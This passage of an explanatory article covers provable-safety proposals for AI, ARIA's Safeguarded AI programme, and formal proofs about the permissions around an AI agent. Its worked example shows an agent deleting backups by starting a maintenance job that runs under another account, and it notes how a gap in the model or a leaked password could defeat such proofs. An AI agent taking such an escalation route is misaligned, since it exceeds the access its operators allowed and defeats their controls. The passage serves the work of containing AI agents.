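Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by requiring a model of only the effects relevant to the specification, rather than of the whole world. The model can deliberately allow for more than is likely to happen, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. For example, the reservoir's designers could assume an inflow of up to 100. The AI system would then have to start releasing water at 900, which would reduce how much water the reservoir could store. The designers would also need evidence that 100 was high enough.

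In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro agrees with most of the specific criticisms but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Language models already write machine-checked proofs for software, which supports the second expectation. But an AI system that is better at mathematics still cannot use a proof to deduce the size of the largest possible storm or detect a broken sensor. AI systems might help to collect and analyse the measurements needed, but that evidence would be scientific and could be wrong.

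The objections are therefore weakest for machines with well-understood physics and a few measurable dangers, and strongest for AI systems that talk to people, because there is no accepted formal description of a sentence's effects or of the harms to avoid.

### What the funded work has produced

The largest test of the proposal is a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its early funding calls, archived on ARIA's *Funded projects* page, were for mathematical ways to represent world models, specifications and proofs about the outputs of neural networks. One project, at the University of Kent, studies how to analyse programs that involve probabilities.

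The programme has since changed direction. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to produce verified software and other systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about possible attacks. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware correct. The projects' goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

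These experiments are still in progress, so they are not yet evidence that the original proposal works. The new direction is closer to the industrial uses of solvers, because software can be described more precisely than the physical world. It also relies on language models' new ability to write long proofs.

### Proofs about the software around an AI system

A more modest approach is to leave the AI model unproved and prove what the software around it allows. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer records but wants to make sure that the agent can never delete backups:

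```
agent's account:         may read records,  may start maintenance jobs
maintenance account:     may delete backups
a maintenance job:       runs the agent's commands under the maintenance account
```

A solver that checks only the agent's own account finds no permission to delete backups. If the formula also includes the other accounts the agent can reach, the solver returns a two-step counterexample in which the agent starts a maintenance job and then deletes a backup. The company can fix this by limiting the commands that a job accepts. With a fixed list of accounts and permissions, the number of routes is finite, so an unsat answer would cover all of them.

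The formula assumes that the agent may attempt any action at any time and includes nothing about the neural network, so the proof takes no longer for a larger AI model and does not depend on the agent's intentions. AWS's tools already analyse the permissions of people and programs this way, and they can treat an AI agent with an account like any other program. Google's verifier can check rules about which programs may run. Companies can also prove properties of the software that enforces the limits, as AWS did for its authorization engine and parts of Firecracker.

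Like the driver checks, this approach depends on an environment model. If the model omits a way to start jobs, or if an employee gives the agent a password, the agent may be able to do something the proof appeared to rule out. The enforcing software must also work as described.

Permissions are also too coarse to prevent many harms. An agent allowed to email customers can send a false email, and the solver cannot distinguish it from a helpful one. Since the proof assumes the agent may misuse every permission it has, the company must either accept that risk or restrict the agent further. It could require a person to approve each email, or have the agent fill in a form, as in the medical chatbot example, but both restrictions make the agent less useful.
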